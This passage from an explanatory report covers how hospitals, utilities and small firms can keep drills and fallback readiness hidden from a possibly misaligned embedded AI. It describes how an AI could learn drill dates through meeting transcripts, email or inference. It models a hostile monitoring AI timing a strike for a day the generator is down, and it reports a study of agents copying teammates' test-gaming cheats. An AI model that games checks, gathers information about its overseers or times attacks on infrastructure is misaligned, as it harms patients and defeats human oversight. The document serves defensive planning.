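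The plant pays for duplicate sensors and valves, and for regular tests of equipment its operators hope never to use. Hospitals can copy the idea only in part. A chemical reactor usually becomes safer when it stops, so a simple device can protect it by shutting it down. A hospital cannot stop treating its patients, and no automatic valve can take over from an intensive care nurse. Its fallback will always depend heavily on people, whose readiness varies more than a valve's.

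### A small team that knows about the test

European banks have a well-developed way of keeping a test secret from the people it tests. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), important financial firms must undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which hired testers attack the firm's live systems as a real intruder might. Significant banks must be tested at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA*.

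A small control team inside the firm manages the test, and ECB guidance describes its members as the only people there who know about it. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), security staff who knew about a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result. The test should therefore be covert, with a codename that doesn't identify it, and the control team should be "as small as possible". Other staff may learn of the test only for compelling reasons, such as a defender having detected the attack, and only if the test managers at the supervising authority agree.

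The test attack should last at least 12 weeks, after about four weeks of gathering intelligence. An AI watching for the test learns less from a period this long than it would from a single drill date. But the tests are expensive and can crash live systems or lose data, so the European Commission limits them to firms for which the risk and complexity are justified.

A hospital can use a control team without running the 12-week attack. The preparedness coordinator, a senior nurse and one board member could choose the dates of unannounced drills and tell nobody else in the hospital. They would have to agree the dates in person, because email would reveal them to any assistant that reads the mailbox. Even under a codename, a meeting would show in their calendars as a time when all three are busy, so they should meet at the same time every week, whether or not they have a drill to plan.

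Secrecy on this scale is risky, because a surprise drill can coincide with a real emergency, and a team of three may not know that the operating theatres are unusually busy that day. The senior nurse should therefore have the authority to call off a drill on the spot, without giving a reason in any message.

### How information gets back to the AI

Human intruders already listen in on the people trying to remove them. Scattered Spider is a criminal group that steals data from large companies and extorts them. In their joint advisory *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025), the FBI and other American, Canadian, Australian and British agencies describe how the group searches a victim's Slack, Teams and email for discussion of the intrusion. Its members frequently join the calls on which staff plan their response, probably to learn how the defenders are hunting them. They sometimes create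 new identities in the company's systems for this purpose and back them up with fake social media profiles.

An embedded AI could attend a meeting without a false identity, because staff may have asked it to take the minutes. A meeting assistant set to join every call in the calendar would also join the call about whether to switch off the hospital's agent. If the assistant saved the transcript to a shared folder, the agent could read it minutes later. Recording can also continue after people think it has stopped. In 2024 Alex Bilzerian, an engineer, reported that the transcription service Otter had emailed him a transcript of his call with a venture capital firm, including hours of the investors' private conversation after he had left.

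A response team can avoid this by meeting in person in a room without phones or computers. If its members are too far apart, they can call one another using numbers from a printed list and check who is on the line. Both methods are slower than a video call, and the team will lack a written record unless someone takes notes by hand. Staff also need to rehearse both methods, because during a crisis people tend to use the tools they use every day.

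Access rules can fail even when an organisation has set them correctly. Microsoft lets customers bar its Copilot Chat assistant from processing any email or document with a "Confidential" label. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that the assistant was still using confidential messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft traced this to an error in its code and rolled out a fix in February, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* reports that Britain's National Health Service was among the organisations that noticed the problem.

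The harm to most customers was probably modest, since drafts, for instance, are personal to the user who wrote them. But the arrangements for a drill would be in the preparedness coordinator's Sent Items folder, and a hospital that wanted to keep the drill date from its AI would have failed as soon as the assistant read the message.

Even when the rule works, it reveals that a protected record exists. A writer at Office365ITPros tested the fix by sending a confidential email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot what it knew. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. If an agent searched for "unannounced drill" and got that answer, it would learn that somebody was planning one. A system that hides sensitive records should respond exactly as it would if they did not exist.

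Removing names and labels may not be enough either. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment and taking measures to conceal where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Employees also give information to AI tools that their employers have not approved. The NCSC's 2026 review warns of staff moving sensitive data to personal devices to use such tools, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*. A software executive quoted in Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* says that almost half of employees use unapproved tools and a third have shared company research or datasets with them. She names no survey, so the figures are only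 a rough indication.

When a nurse pastes a drill report into a chatbot on her phone, the danger is smaller than it first appears, because the chatbot is separate from the hospital's agent and has no control over the roster. The risk grows if the chatbot's polished version goes back into a shared folder, or if the chatbot and the agent share a memory. Banning chatbots would probably just lead staff to hide their use. Giving the nurse a report form short enough that she doesn't want assistance would help more.

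### What the hospital loses without AI monitoring

The biggest drawback of separation is that the AI can no longer watch the standby equipment for faults. Suppose AI monitoring cuts a generator's downtime from 11%, the earlier figure for hidden faults with one test a year, to 2%. If the monitoring AI is hostile and can wait 90 days, it has an 84% chance of finding a day when the generator is down. Without the monitoring data, it would have to attack without knowing whether the generator was down, and would succeed 11% of the time.

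Let e be the number of ordinary emergencies a year, such as power cuts, and a the number of hostile strikes. The expected number of times a year that the fallback fails when the hospital needs it is

without AI monitoring: 0.11e + 0.11a

with AI monitoring: 0.02e + 0.84a

Monitoring is better if 0.73a is less than 0.09e. If a strike and an emergency do equal harm, this means monitoring is better only when there is fewer than about one strike for every eight emergencies. A strike could well do much more harm than a power cut, since an attacker can disrupt the patient records on the same night and interfere with the repairs. If a strike does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about one strike for every 800 emergencies.

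The 84% comes from the simplest version of the earlier arithmetic. The table repeats the calculation with the two more realistic versions.

| Assumption | Chance that a watching AI succeeds | Threshold, equal harm | Threshold, strike 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent days, attack always works on a weak day | 0.84 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 800 |
| Attack works half the time on a weak day and 5% of the time on a ready one | 0.43 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 370 |
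| Faults last five days on average | 0.32 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 230 |

These changes raise the threshold by at most a factor of about four, so the amount of damage a strike would do matters far more than the details of the generator.

The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. If each has two emergencies a year, a threshold of one strike per 800 emergencies allows 15 strikes a year across the country. Nobody has documented an AI choosing to strike a hospital because its fallback was weak, so past experience favours monitoring. But hospitals often buy from the same suppliers, so many strikes could come at once. A single misaligned model that worked in all 6,000 hospitals and struck each of them once would cause as many strikes as the threshold allows in 400 years.

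The comparison may also overstate the benefit of AI monitoring, because it assumes the alternative is one test a year. At the same fault rate, monthly tests by a mechanic would limit hidden faults to about 1% of the time, less than with the AI in this example. Frequent tests take the mechanic's time and wear out the equipment, but they need not reveal anything to the AI. AI monitoring is therefore most valuable for things that people cannot easily test every month.

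Local alarms avoid most of the trade-off. A simple circuit with no network connection can light a lamp when the starter battery is low, the fuel runs short or the coolant is too cold. The American safety code for health care facilities, NFPA 99, already calls for a battery-powered alarm panel outside the generator room, where staff can see it. If such alarms caught three-quarters of hidden faults immediately, the generator in the example would be down about 3% of the time instead of 11%. The hospital would get most of the benefit of AI monitoring without showing the AI anything directly.

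Someone has to read the panel and act on it. A ten-minute round on each of three daily shifts takes about 180 hours a year, roughly a tenth of a full-time job, and the hospital also has to pay for the equipment. Fixed alarms also miss slow deterioration that a predictive model might catch weeks earlier. The hospital could regain some of that early warning by letting an AI study readings from previous years and suggest better alarm settings. The AI would learn how generators fail, but it would not know whether the hospital's generator currently works.

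### A second AI to watch the fallback

The hospital could also give the monitoring to a second AI that does nothing else. This AI would know when the fallback was weak but would have no control over rosters, records or medication lists. The agent that controls those would not have this information. Acting alone, even a hostile monitor could then do little except fail to report a fault. The arrangement can therefore work even if neither AI is fully trustworthy.

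The separation works only if the two AI systems are independent. Suppose each has a 1 in 100 chance of being misaligned. If those chances are unrelated, the probability that both are misaligned is 1 in 10,000. If both products run on the same underlying model, it is close to 1 in 100, because whatever went wrong in training affects both. This is another common-cause failure, and the hospital may not be able to detect it, since two suppliers can rent the same model and sell it under different names.

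Independence would require different models, from developers that did not train either one on the other's output. The two AIs should run on separate machines with separate administrators, and share no files or messages. Neither should summarise the other's work. The monitor should be able to read sensors but not alter the records, and should send its warnings only to a screen that people read. A mechanic should still start the generator every month to check the monitor's reports. Meeting all these conditions would make a second AI cost far more than its subscription fee.

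*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) makes the need for this separation clearer. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, studied how AI agents affect one another by giving them programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Some agents could also see a shared record of their teammates' work. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most.

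| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

The last row matters most for a hospital that wants one AI to check another. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But this didn't stop the cheating from spreading, because the rejected work stayed in the record and 59 of the 172 agents that then read it cheated as well.

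Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated when it did. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

In a hospital, the equivalent of the automatic check might be a script that accepts any drill report with every box filled in. If the agent copied last month's report and changed the date, the script would accept it, and a monitoring AI that reads the accepted reports would see how to satisfy the script without doing the work. People should mark a report as accepted only after checking it against something else, such as a sign-in sheet, and should remove rejected reports from the files that AIs read. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected work stops the spread, but recommends testing this.

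Starting each session afresh also seems to help. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A monitor could therefore read each report in a new session, without seeing the outcomes of earlier reports.

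Results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A hospital should test the exact model it plans to use, both alone and alongside the other agent's work, because agents that behaved well alone often cheated when other agents were present.

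The behaviour in these experiments is quite different from the danger that a second AI should guard against. The agents copied a shortcut in programming tasks but did not conspire against their operators, and no experiment involved drill records. Evidence from outside the laboratory is also uncertain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that seems to have spread among agents through a message board. It notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have influenced mainly those that had started to misbehave.

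Two AIs that share records are not two independent checks. A second AI is a reasonable way to watch for gradual wear if the hospital can afford to keep the two fully apart. Otherwise, the alarm panel is safer and much cheaper.

### What a hospital, a utility and a small firm could manage

A 300-bed hospital cannot disconnect its business network for weeks, because doctors need test results and patient records every hour. But it can put its two generators on controls that the business network cannot reach, and have staff read the alarm panel on every shift. Three people can plan the unannounced drills in person. A supervisor can keep the list of drilled nurses on paper and compare it with each roster before the nursing director signs it. These measures mainly take staff time and need no rare skills. The hospital will find it harder to keep meeting assistants and email summaries away from sensitive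 discussions, because staff like them and suppliers often switch them on by default.

A power or water utility can go further, since it already employs engineers who know its control systems. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, written for American water utilities, suggests mapping every connection into the operational technology (OT), removing dependencies on office systems, testing a step-by-step isolation plan and keeping a printed copy offline. A utility with one treatment works could probably do all of this. One with 80 remote pumping stations depends on telephone companies to communicate with them, and would need enough trained staff with vehicles to run the most important stations by hand.

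A CISA official told Cybersecurity Dive that a power company short of capacity can supply a hospital before a shopping centre, but that water systems cannot prioritise customers this way. CISA has begun assessing how well individual operators could run in isolation. Its regional offices, which do much of this work, have lost many staff, so most utilities should not wait for a visit.

A car rental company with ten employees has no engineers and no control over how its software supplier uses AI. The NCSC expects organisations with old technology and few resources to fall behind and become more attractive targets, according to techUK. The British government now pays 75% of the cost of a small firm's first Cyber Essentials certificate. The certificate covers basic protections such as software updates and access controls, so it would not show whether the firm could operate without its AI.

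The firm can still take a few useful precautions at almost no cost. Each evening an employee can print the next day's bookings, with customers' phone numbers. Once a week someone can copy the customer records to a disk and unplug it, and once a month they can restore a file from the disk to check that the copy works. A small firm also has less to hide, because much of the information about its readiness was never on a computer. The owner knows who can take a booking by hand, and she can check this by turning the software off one quiet afternoon and serving customers from the printout.
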